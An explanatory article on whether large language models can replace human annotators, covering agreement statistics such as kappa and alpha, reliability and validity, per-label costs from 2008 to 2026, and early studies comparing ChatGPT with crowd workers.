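# Language models as annotators and raters: the case for replacing human raters and its limits

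## Human labels, model labels and how agreement is measured

Annotation, or labelling, means assigning a category or a score to an item, such as a tweet, a news article or a chatbot's answer, by following written instructions. Until recently, people produced almost all labels. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers and AI developers have increasingly given this work to large language models, the systems behind such chatbots, and many studies now examine whether models can replace human annotators. Understanding these studies requires knowing how people and models produce labels, and how those labels are compared using a handful of statistics.

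### What labels are for, and who supplied them

A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, learns from examples labelled with their categories, and its developers need more labelled examples to test it. Social scientists often use the labels themselves as measurements, for instance to count how often a view occurs and to see who holds it. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) used tweets and news articles about content moderation on social media, labelled by relevance, topic and stance towards a US law, among other categories. Developers of AI systems also need judgements of what those systems write, such as which of two answers is more helpful.

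Gilardi and colleagues describe an older division of labour that often had two tiers. Trained annotators, typically research assistants, learnt a codebook (the written instructions that define the categories and explain how to apply them) and carefully labelled a small set. Their labels became the reference labels, or gold standard, which researchers treat as correct when scoring other annotators. Crowd workers, who are paid a small sum per task on an online platform, then produced most of the labels.

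The best-known platform is Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). A requester posts a short form, sets the price and the number of different accounts that should fill it in, and can admit only workers who have passed a test or have a good record. Workers choose their own tasks. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, bought ten labels for every item in five language tasks, a total of 21,690 labels, for $25.82. When rating emotions in news headlines, a single worker was less reliable than a single expert, but the average of four workers agreed with the experts about as well as one expert did. The exception was fear, for which even ten workers were not enough. In another task, workers identified the sense of the word "president" in 177 passages. Their majority vote differed from the reference label once, because the reference label wrongly classified the Egyptian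 president as the head of a company.

Crowd labour on this scale made very large training sets possible. *ImageNet*, a database of pictures for training and testing image classifiers, held 3.2 million images when its creators first described it. MTurk workers had helped to collect them. Several workers checked each image, and a poster on ImageNet (2009) reports an average accuracy above 97%.

### One text through a model annotator

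*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses the example of a conversation in which a student sets a study goal for the week, to catch up on geography reading. The codebook defines a scale for how specific the goal is, with 0 for a goal stated only in vague terms, 1 for a goal with some terms explained, and 2 for a goal with nothing vague left in it. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the task and the scale, then sends it to the model with the conversation. The labelling is zero-shot if the prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples.

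The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selects one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At 0 the output is nearly fixed, though it can still vary slightly. The answer is prose, which for the geography conversation was a list of five observations followed by a score of 1. A program still has to extract the label, and the same score might be written as "two" or as "this conversation scores a 2". Fang and colleagues therefore recommend structured output, which forces the answer into a set format with one field for a whole number. The researcher repeats the procedure for each text, preferably in a new session, as Gilardi and colleagues did with their tweets, so that earlier items cannot influence later ones.

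Sometimes no label can be extracted from a model's answer, and how researchers handle these cases affects the results. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), GPT-4o returned labels in Polish for 14 Polish texts and asked for more input instead of classifying in eight other cases. The researchers filled the gaps with "not offensive" or "not polite", so a few labels in their data record no judgement. The scoring program in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead marks an answer invalid if it finds no label, and the accuracy figure excludes invalid answers. The paper points out that high agreement on the remaining answers does not establish that the model reliably gives a usable answer.

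Judging the quality of an output is a different task from labelling a text, although models do both using the same method. When a model annotator decides whether a tweet concerns content moderation, a codebook defines what counts, and careful readers should mostly agree. A model judge (also called "LLM-as-a-judge") rates another system's answer or chooses between two answers. Some outputs can be checked independently, for example by running code. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) observe in *ALTRA-TEST* that response quality has no such ground truth, so human judgement itself defines the correct label. A judge may also favour text from its own model. To avoid this, *Same question, different history* (2026), which used two models to label answers from eleven, did not let either model label its own answers.

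### Accuracy, agreement and chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 texts, and each labels 10 as positive, for example as hate speech. Five texts get a positive label from both coders.

| | Coder B: positive | Coder B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: positive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: negative | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percentage agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of items to which both coders give the same label. Here it is (5 + 85) / 100, or 90%. If coder B's labels are the reference, 90% is also coder A's accuracy.

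Precision and recall measure agreement on the positives alone. Precision is the share of A's positives that the reference also counts as positive, here 5 of 10. Recall is the share of the reference's positives that A found, again 5 of 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.5. With more than two categories, researchers usually compute F1 for each and average the results. A coder who marked every text negative would also reach 90% accuracy against B, but would have a recall of zero.

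The trouble with raw agreement is that some of it would occur anyway. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the standard correction. If A and B each marked a tenth of the texts at random, both would say "positive" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them and "negative" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa asks how much of the remaining room the coders used:

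kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each coder had marked 50 of the 100 texts positive, with 45 in common, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Raw agreement therefore overstates how well coders agree when a category is rare. Most of the 90% in the table comes from texts that almost anyone would label as not hate speech, so it is weak evidence that the coders can recognise hate speech. Real data show the same pattern. The two models in *Same question, different history* agreed on 97% of answers about a category that covered roughly 5% of them, but kappa was 0.60. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral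 students code 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Raw agreement was 88.0% for fiscal policy and 88.7% for Western dysfunction, a rarer category, but chance-corrected agreement was 0.73 for fiscal policy and 0.39 for Western dysfunction.

Some researchers regard the lower number as an artefact; *Same question, different history* calls kappa "deflated" in such cases. Artstein and Poesio disagree. They argue persuasively that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and that when one category is very common, coders who don't distinguish between categories will also agree often. They show that for a rare category, kappa is close to the share of one coder's positives that the other coder also marked, which is one half in the table. Kappa's real weakness here is that it rests on few cases. If A and B had shared six positives instead of five, kappa would have risen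 from 0.44 to 0.56. Nakamura and colleagues warn that with 100 texts and a rare category, changing a single label can move their coefficient sharply.

Their coefficient is Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha calculates chance agreement from all coders' labels pooled together, whereas kappa uses how often each coder uses each label. The choice hardly matters in the example above, where alpha is 0.45. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to kappa on principle because two coders who differ systematically in how often they use a category have lower chance agreement and can therefore score higher. Artstein and Poesio also prefer pooling for testing reliability, but note that the difference is small in practice and shrinks as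 coders are added.

Alpha's practical advantages are larger. It works with any number of coders, even when some labels are missing, and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale, from a candidate who is sure to lose to one who is likely to win. Most disagreements were only one step apart, so alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the steps into account and 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated categories.

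Fang and colleagues' study goals provide an example of alpha applied to a model's scores. On ten conversations, the model and the experts gave the same score three times, and the model scored one point higher than the experts in the other seven. The average squared difference is 0.7, and pairing the twenty scores at random would give 0.9, so alpha is 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 0.22. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores would be higher, about 0.69, because correlation ignores a constant shift.

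There is no way to calculate how high a coefficient has to be, and Artstein and Poesio call the decision "little more than a black art". Content analysts have traditionally asked for 0.8 and allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67. Medical researchers commonly call anything between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate, so the kappa of 0.44 would pass in medical research but not in content analysis. Omar and colleagues, whose tasks include subjective ones, take 0.2 as enough to show that annotators share some signal.

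### Reference labels, second annotators and repeat runs

Studies of model annotators report three quantities that are easy to confuse, partly because the same formulas serve for all of them.

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 measure agreement with a reference label. These scores are only as reliable as the reference, as the case of the Egyptian president shows. The highest achievable score is also unknown. Omar and colleagues note that when the reference is a majority vote, individual human annotators disagree with it too, so a score of 80% may be poor on one task and as good as any person's on another.

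Agreement between independent annotators can be measured without knowing the correct labels. It tests whether the instructions lead different people to the same label. Hayes and Krippendorff insist that the annotators work separately. Annotators who discuss hard cases may agree for reasons that are not in the instructions, and a new team could not reproduce their labels. Low agreement can mean that the annotators were careless or the instructions were poor, but it can also mean that the text supports more than one reading, in which case the disagreement is informative.

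Repeatability is how often an annotator gives the same item the same label a second time. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, calls it stability and ties it to a single coder's inconsistency over time. It is very easy to measure for a model, and researchers often report it under another name. In their comparison of ChatGPT with MTurk workers, Gilardi and colleagues report "intercoder agreement" for both, but the human figure compares two people and the ChatGPT figure compares two runs of one model. Two runs share everything the model learnt in training, including any misreading of the codebook, so the ChatGPT figure is closer to a measure of repeatability than to one of agreement between two people.

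*Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) found that runs of the same model agreed more closely than different models did. When each model applied categories it had drawn up itself, average alpha between its runs ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across models. Between different models, it was 0.66 to 0.72. Even the higher figures should be read with caution, because the models left between a quarter and two fifths of the material uncoded, and two blanks counted as agreement.

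*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) treats human and model repeatability as different kinds of reliability. An expert annotated each of several ancient myths three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months, while each model ran ten times in quick succession. The expert's repeatability therefore reflects fading memory and changes of mind, while the models' reflects mainly the randomness of their output.

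### Reliability and validity

A labelling procedure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if the result captures the concept the researcher has in mind. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition of validity, because if coders cannot agree, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. Reliability does not guarantee validity, however, since two observers may share a prejudice. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) applies the same caution to model labels, because coders can consistently agree on the wrong thing.

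Reliability is easy to increase in ways that reduce validity. Nakamura and colleagues mention a rule that counts a keyword. Anyone can replicate the count, but it may have little to do with the concept being measured. Similarly, an instruction to code every unclear case as negative can raise agreement while making the measure worse.

In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026), a model read 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI and scored each from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI. The senders had also answered survey questions about the same concerns. Five runs of the model agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations (an agreement measure for numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) above 0.99. But the model's scores correlated with the senders' own survey answers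 at only 0.03 to 0.18.

The model may still have read the texts correctly. Its prompt captured how prominently a text expressed concern, while the survey measured how strongly the sender felt it. Business associations in particular voiced more concern in public than in the survey. The scores might work well for studying public rhetoric, but they would be nearly useless as a measure of what the organisations reported privately. Their near-perfect repeatability does not show which of the two they measure.

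Agreement with reference labels comes closer to testing validity, because people who understand the concept produce those labels. But they also work from a codebook, so their labels can reproduce its omissions and errors. An agreement score also does not show why two labels differ. When Fang and colleagues examined study goals that the model had rated too high, they found that it had described one favorably as "specific, measurable, and actionable". Educational researchers treat these as separate qualities, and the codebook covered only specificity. After several revisions of the prompt, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.89. Fang and colleagues add that no prompt helps if the text does not contain the concept, as when someone tries to infer personality from a few social media posts.

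Better wording helps human coders as well. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their 14 studies with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The gain is good evidence that the first version was ambiguous. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the texts and decide whether the sharper definition matches the concept the original study set out to measure.

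## The argument from cost and speed

The case for replacing human annotators with models has three premises:

1. Research and AI evaluation need more judgements than people can supply.
2. Models supply judgements faster and at a small fraction of the price.
3. Model judgements are close enough to human ones for the purpose at hand.

If all three premises hold, models should do the labeling. Studies often report price and accuracy together, but price is evidence only for the second premise, since a wrong label costs as much to produce as a right one.

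The first premise is truer for some users than for others. Gilardi and colleagues drew one of their samples from a collection of 2.6 million tweets. Their figures imply a price of about nine cents for an MTurk label, so labelling the whole collection would have cost around $234,000, but they didn't need to do that. They labelled about as many texts as it takes to train a classifier, which can then sort the rest cheaply. The premise holds better for developers of AI systems, because each new version of a chatbot writes new answers, and ratings of the old answers do not carry over.

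### Prices per label, 2021 to 2023

The first accounts of cost predate ChatGPT. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to label training examples for smaller models. OpenAI then charged by the token, at $400 for 10 million, and each request included a few labelled examples as well as the text. Labelling a sentence from a film review therefore cost $0.0023 with two examples and $0.0069 with eight. Wang and colleagues used Google's crowd-labelling rates as the human price, which averaged $0.11 for a short text.

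The study also compared the cost of training a smaller model to the same performance with GPT-3 labels and with human labels. For film reviews, $1.10 of GPT-3 labels worked as well as $27.50 of human labels, a saving of 96%. On seven of the nine tasks the saving was only 50 to 75%, even though a GPT-3 label cost roughly a fifteenth of the human price or less when the prompt contained the fewest examples. The saving was probably smaller than the price gap because GPT-3 made more mistakes, so the smaller model needed more of its labels to learn equally well. When the budget was ample, human labels gave the best results.

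Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, found a similar saving on the same film reviews. A later version of GPT-3 labelled 3,000 sentences in 14 minutes for $11.31. Ding and colleagues estimated from interviews with linguists and professional annotators that people would take 1,000 minutes and cost $221 to $300. A classifier trained on the GPT-3 labels reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for one trained on human labels.

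Their harder tasks show that price is a poor measure of label quality. In one, GPT-3 had to decide which of 64 relations, such as "head of government", linked two names in a sentence. Each request had to include an example of every relation, which raised the price to about seven cents a label, still half or less of the human price. The labels were useless for training classifiers. Those trained on 384 of them had an F1 below 0.002, while one trained on 704 human labels reached 0.34. Another task was to find and classify names in texts about AI. Labeling 100 texts cost $15.39 with GPT-3 and $17 to $43 with people, but the human labels produced a far better classifier.

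ChatGPT lowered the price of simple labels again. Ding and colleagues used it to repeat the film-review task for $1.50. Gilardi and colleagues found it more accurate than crowd workers on most of their tasks and paid less than $0.003 a label, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023), Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching used the more expensive GPT-4 to label slightly over 200,000 texts for about $420, or roughly a fifth of a cent per text.

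The factor of thirty depends on how much a requester chooses to pay people. Snow and colleagues paid about an eighth of a cent per label in 2008, less than half of what a ChatGPT label cost fifteen years later. All four accounts of model prices also leave out some of the human work involved. Wang and colleagues ignored the cost of choosing a prompt and selecting workers, and Ding and colleagues excluded the time for writing instructions and training annotators. The $420 covers only OpenAI's charges. Pangakis and colleagues insist that researchers check a model against human labels, but they took their own human labels from the studies they were replicating.

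### Prices in 2026

Wang and colleagues predicted that model prices would fall while the price of human annotation stayed level or rose. Model prices have fallen. GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper of two models that OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The input price is one four-hundredth of what Wang and colleagues paid. GPT-6 Sol, the more capable model, costs $2 and $10. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced an 80% price cut for Luna's predecessor, lists document analysis and an annotation task, the classification of customer interactions, as work that lower prices make economical.

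How fast the price is falling depends on what is held constant. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of scoring 75% on a multiple-choice science exam fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months. The fall slows as a capability ages, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% after two years. The slower rate probably applies better to simple annotation, which models have been able to do for years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

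*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports much slower price declines. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of any one model fell by only about 10% a year, and quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token.

These findings are compatible, and together they show that nearly all the savings come from switching to a newer model. OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens, 300 times the price of Luna. Someone who keeps the same model as an annotator for several years gets little of the 13-fold fall in price.

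### A budget for 100,000 texts

Suppose a researcher wants labels for 100,000 short texts. Each request to the model contains 1,000 tokens, mostly the codebook, and each answer contains 20. One run costs $11 with Luna and $220 with Sol. A crowd label costs nine cents, as in Gilardi and colleagues' study. Writing and testing the codebook takes 40 hours at $30 an hour, whoever does the labelling.

Pangakis and colleagues recommend that at least two experts label a random sample of 250 to 1,250 texts, or more when a category is very rare. They also had the model label each text seven times, because disagreement between runs helps identify difficult cases. In the most careful plan below, two experts each label 1,000 texts, spending a minute on each and again earning $30 an hour.

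| Plan | Codebook | Labelling | Expert sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, one crowd worker per text | $1,200 | $9,000 | none | $10,200 |
| One model run, Sol | $1,200 | $220 | none | $1,420 |
| One model run, Luna | $1,200 | $11 | none | $1,211 |
| Seven model runs and expert sample, Sol | $1,200 | $1,540 | $1,000 | $3,740 |
| Seven model runs and expert sample, Luna | $1,200 | $77 | $1,000 | $2,277 |

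A crowd label costs about 800 times as much as a Luna label, but the full crowd plan costs only about four and a half times as much as the validated Luna plan. Human work makes up 97% of the Luna plan's cost, so a free model would save just $77. If Sol's price fell 13-fold, human work would make up 95% of the cost of its validated plan too. As models get cheaper, nearly all of the budget goes to the codebook and the expert sample.

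A single unchecked run is cheapest, but it gives the researcher no evidence that the third premise holds for these texts. The crowd plan is also unchecked. Adding the same expert sample would bring its cost to $11,200, and using several workers per text would cost several times more.

The savings also depend on the size of the project, because validation costs $1,000 whether there are 5,000 texts or 100,000. Below about 11,000 texts, seven Luna runs with an expert sample cost more than one unchecked crowd label per text. Many research projects are that small. The four samples in Gilardi and colleagues' study held 6,183 texts in total. If the crowd labels need checking too, the model is cheaper at any size.

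Letting the model reason or having people review the difficult cases can wipe out most of the saving. If Sol wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each label, seven runs would cost $8,540, nearly as much as the crowd workers, though Luna would still cost only $427. Pangakis and colleagues suggest using repeated runs to identify difficult cases for human review. In their data, the seven runs agreed completely on 85.1% of texts. If the same proportion agreed here, 14,900 texts would need review, which would cost $7,450 with a single expert paid 50 cents per text. A researcher who wants to keep the project cheap will have to review only a sample of them.

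### Gains besides price

The most obvious advantage of models is speed. Ding and colleagues estimated that people take 20 seconds to label a sentence, so 100,000 sentences would take about 560 hours of work. GPT-3, answering five requests at a time, would have needed less than eight hours. The difference in waiting time is smaller, since crowd workers also work in parallel and models are not always quick. Pangakis and colleagues needed two to three hours for seven passes over 1,000 texts. At that pace, 100,000 texts would take more than a week of continuous running. In a project that validates the model's labels, the experts' 33 hours of reading may be the main delay.

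A model also applies the same instructions to the last text as to the first. Pangakis and colleagues note that human coders get tired, lose concentration and gradually change their understanding of a category. The model's consistency is an advantage, but a model that misreads the codebook will probably repeat the mistake throughout the dataset. The mistakes of many different crowd workers partly cancel out, although human errors can also run in one direction, especially when the coders come from similar backgrounds.

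Perhaps the most useful gain is that researchers can revise their codebook partway through a project. If they find that a definition is ambiguous, they can rewrite it and have Luna label all 100,000 texts again for $11. Relabeling with crowd workers costs another $9,000, which is a strong incentive to keep a bad codebook. However, Pangakis and colleagues advise that the experts may still need to label their sample again after a fundamental change to the codebook.

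Finally, a model can label hate speech or descriptions of violence that would distress a person. People still have to read some of these texts to validate the labels, but in the budget above, two experts read 1,000 texts instead of a crowd reading 100,000.

### Models that disappear or change

Pangakis and colleagues list reproducibility among the advantages of models over people, but it lasts only as long as the model stays available. Ding and colleagues used text-davinci-003, which no longer appears in OpenAI's price list, so other researchers cannot buy the same labels again to check the result. Gilardi and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo in spring 2023. That name is still on the list, but the dated versions beside it are from November 2023 and later, so it may now refer to a different model.

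Researchers who fine-tune a model (train it further on their own labelled examples) face the same problem. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and customers will keep their fine-tuned models only until the company retires the base models.

Researchers cannot rehire the MTurk workers of 2008 either, and content analysts have never required it, since they test a codebook on new people. A new model can provide the same kind of test, but it cannot supply the original labels. If those labels are published, others can repeat the statistical analysis, but they cannot extend it to new texts with the same annotator. Pangakis and colleagues suggest open-source models as a remedy, since a researcher can keep a copy. Running such a model takes some work, and it is often a less capable annotator than the best closed ones.

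Researchers can reuse expert labels to test each new model. Once they have 1,000 labels, testing a replacement costs about 11 cents with Luna, but the test is valid only if the labels were not in the new model's training data. To guard against this problem, Pangakis and colleagues used only datasets from password-protected archives or directly from the researchers who had collected them.

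## First comparisons of ChatGPT with crowd workers

Within two months of ChatGPT's release, researchers began testing whether its labels were good enough for its low price to matter. Three early studies compared it with MTurk workers on hate speech in February 2023, content moderation in March and party politics in April. All three reached conclusions favourable to the model.

These first comparisons are now out of date, since OpenAI has released far better models and the crowd has changed. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, notes that the crowd labels in the April study date from early March 2023, before many crowd workers used language models. A label bought on MTurk today may come from a model, so it would be hard to repeat these comparisons under the original conditions.

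### Three kinds of annotator and one codebook

The March study, by Gilardi and colleagues, became the best known. They took most of their texts from an earlier project of their own on content moderation, the practice by which social media platforms remove or flag posts. The final version, published in July 2023, covers 6,183 texts in four samples.

| Sample | Texts | Tasks | ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance |
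|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on content moderation, 2020–21 | 2,382 | relevance, topic, stance, both framing tasks | 70% |
| Tweets by members of the US Congress, 2017–22 | 1,856 | relevance, policy frames | 83% |
| News articles on content moderation, 2020–21 | 1,606 | relevance, problem/solution frames | 81% |
| Tweets on content moderation, January 2023 | 339 | relevance, problem/solution frames | 59% |

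Relevance means that a text is about content moderation or, for the Congress tweets, about politics. The topic task has six categories, such as complaints about suspended accounts. Stance is the author's attitude to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In the first framing task, the annotator decides whether a text presents moderation as a problem (for example, a restriction on free speech), as a solution (for example, to hate speech) or as neither. In the second, the annotator chooses from fourteen policy frames, such as economy, morality, and health and safety.

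Some of the distinctions are subtle. A tweet about Twitter's flagging policy is relevant, but a tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter flagged as "disputed" is not, because it was moderated but does not discuss moderation.

Three political science students, working independently, produced the reference labels. MTurk workers received the same instructions, and two of them labelled each text. Gilardi and colleagues admitted only US workers whom Amazon classes as "Masters", with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo, received the same instructions and no labelled examples. It labelled each text four times, twice at temperature 1 and twice at 0.2.

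ChatGPT was more accurate than the workers on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. Two MTurk workers gave a text the same label 56% of the time, and two students 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91% of texts at the higher temperature and 97% at the lower one. ChatGPT tended to be more accurate on tasks where the students agreed more (a correlation of 0.46), but its lead over the workers tended to be larger where the students agreed less (−0.37). Both correlations are uncertain because there were so few tasks.

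### The preprint and the published article

The press reports and the workers' reply concerned the preprint of March 2023, a narrower study that used only the 2,382 tweets in the first row of the table, with two students as trained annotators. ChatGPT was more accurate than the workers on relevance, stance and the two framing tasks, but less accurate on topics. Its lead on relevance was slight, while on the other three tasks it scored between 2.2 and 3.4 times as high as the workers. Not every tweet went through all five tasks, which would have produced 11,910 pairs of tweet and task. The number of labels implies 6,316.

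The published article added the other three samples, changed "four out of five tasks" to "most tasks", and raised the estimate of how much cheaper ChatGPT was from twenty times to thirty. The new samples make it less likely that the result was specific to one set of tweets, but they do not broaden the result much, since all the texts are in English and concern either content moderation or US politics.

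### How much the accuracy figures can support

ChatGPT's accuracy on stance was 78.7%, so from the preprint's ratios, the workers' accuracy must have been between 23% and 36%. Random guessing among the three answers would average 33%. ChatGPT did far better than guessing, but much of its lead came from the workers' low accuracy.

Snow and colleagues had shown in 2008 that a crowd's combined labels can be more accurate than those of its individual members. Gilardi and colleagues had only two workers per text, so they could not take a majority vote. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) repeated the comparison on a different task with 415 workers and combined their labels. The crowd reached 81.5% accuracy, and GPT-4, a stronger model than the one Gilardi and colleagues tested, reached 83.6%. Some combinations of crowd and model labels reached about 87%, so the crowd's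 labels still added information that the model's lacked.

Gilardi and colleagues calculated accuracy only on texts that both trained student annotators labeled the same way. This excluded about a fifth of the texts on average, and about half in the preprint's policy-frame task. The remaining texts are probably easier, so the reported accuracy is probably higher than it would be on the full samples. In the stance task, the annotators agreed on 78.3% of tweets, and ChatGPT matched their label on 78.7% of those, or about 62% of all tweets. The tweets on which the annotators disagreed have no reference label for comparison.

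ChatGPT's lead over the workers is more reliable than its absolute scores. To cancel a 25-point lead on four fifths of the texts, the workers would have to be more than 90 points ahead on the excluded fifth. The result for policy frames is less certain because half the texts were excluded. The workers would cancel ChatGPT's lead there if they were as far ahead on the excluded half as they were behind on the other half.

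Under the same rule, ChatGPT cannot be more accurate than the students, because the labels they agreed on are correct by definition. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Replace the Underpaid Workers Who Train AI, Researchers Say* nevertheless reported that ChatGPT had labelled more accurately than trained annotators.

None of these percentages is corrected for chance agreement. Two people who click at random agree half the time when there are two labels, a third of the time when there are three, and 7% of the time when there are fourteen. Across the study's eleven combinations of sample and task, chance agreement averages about 33%. Correcting the reported averages for this, as Cohen's kappa does, gives roughly 0.34 for the workers, 0.69 for the students, and 0.87 and 0.96 for ChatGPT at the two temperatures. The true values are probably lower, because some labels are more common than others. The correction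 very likely doesn't change the order of the three groups.

Some of the accuracy scores look much weaker when compared with chance. Giving every 2023 tweet the more common of the two relevance labels would score at least 50%, so ChatGPT's 59% is poor. High accuracy can also hide a failure to find a rare category. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, therefore reported precision, recall and F1 as well. They tested several models on tweets from US news media. GPT-4 was as good as their best trained classifier at recognising political content. With one prompt, however, it found only about a tenth of the tweets that contained an exemplar, an individual case used to illustrate a wider issue. Human coders agreed about equally well on the two tasks, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.84, so their agreement did not predict the model's failure on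 one of them.

Gilardi and colleagues added the 2023 tweets to check whether ChatGPT was relying on texts it had memorised in training. Its accuracy on relevance was 11 points lower for these than for the older tweets, as would be expected if it had memorised the older ones. They suggest instead that ChatGPT misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users because the prompt contained no such example. In the other task on the 2023 tweets, ChatGPT did much better than the workers. Memorising tweets would also have helped little, since the reference labels came from the team's own project and are unlikely to have appeared online beside the texts. Memorisation is therefore probably not the main reason for ChatGPT's success, although the test used only 339 tweets.

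But if their explanation is right and the errors are concentrated in tweets about suspended users, a researcher who wants to know how much of the debate concerned suspensions could get a badly wrong answer.

### Repeat runs and open models

Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had higher agreement than the trained annotators. But ChatGPT's figures measure only how consistently it repeats its own labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) distinguishes agreement between runs from agreement between prompts and between models. Agreement between two different models would be a closer counterpart to agreement between two trained annotators.

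A researcher can easily raise the agreement between a model's runs by lowering its temperature. In a follow-up by the Zurich group, *Open-source LLMs for text annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2024), lowering the temperature of LLaMA-1, an open model, from 0.9 to 0.2 raised agreement between its runs from 46.7% to 84.8%. Accuracy often rose too, for example from 53.7% to 70.7% on stance. On the relevance of the 2020–21 tweets, however, both LLaMA-1 and GPT-3.5 became more consistent but less accurate. A low temperature is still sensible for annotation, but ChatGPT's 97% agreement between runs is not evidence that it was more reliable than the students.

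In an earlier version of the follow-up, *Open-Source Large Language Models Outperform Crowd Workers and Approach ChatGPT*, Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2023) tested whether two free models, HuggingChat and FLAN-T5, could do the same work on the 6,183 texts. On average, the open models beat the MTurk workers on six of the eleven tasks, and ChatGPT beat the workers on ten. With the best settings for each task, the open models beat the workers on nine. Six is the fairer figure because Alizadeh and colleagues found no pattern in which settings worked best, so a researcher without reference labels could not have picked them.

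In the 2024 version, which used 9,777 texts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both beat the workers on all eleven tasks, and LLaMA-3 8b, a small open model, beat them on ten. On the texts from before 2023, every open model beat the workers on every task with three or more categories. The most likely explanation for such consistent wins, even by the weaker models, is that the workers did very badly on those tasks, as the stance figures suggest. Even so, Alizadeh and colleagues advise labelling 100 to 250 texts by hand before using any model on a new dataset or task.

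### Party membership as the correct answer

*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) tested how well the model, experts and crowd workers could guess from a single tweet whether its author was a Democrat or a Republican. The 500 tweets, half from each party, came from US senators in the two months before the 2020 election, so the correct answers were public record and no human reference labels were needed. As a result, no tweets had to be dropped because coders disagreed, and a model could in principle do better than experts.

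Ten MTurk workers classified each tweet. In a pilot without strict quality checks, workers had done no better than chance. Törnberg then admitted only MTurk Masters and added four control questions with obvious answers, such as "If one thing is certain, I am a Democrat!", to each batch of 50 tweets. He excluded any worker who got one of them wrong. The April 2023 version also describes rejecting work whose accuracy was indistinguishable from chance. This rule favours the workers in the comparison because it uses the correct answers to remove poor work.

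The version published in 2024 compares GPT-4 with crowd workers, three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields, and two classifiers trained on 10,000 other messages.

| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Experts, majority vote | 86.0% |
| MTurk workers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| Experts, average | 83.0% |
| BERT, a trained language model | 80.8% |
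| MTurk workers, average | 80.4% |
| Naive Bayes, a classifier that counts words | 79.2% |

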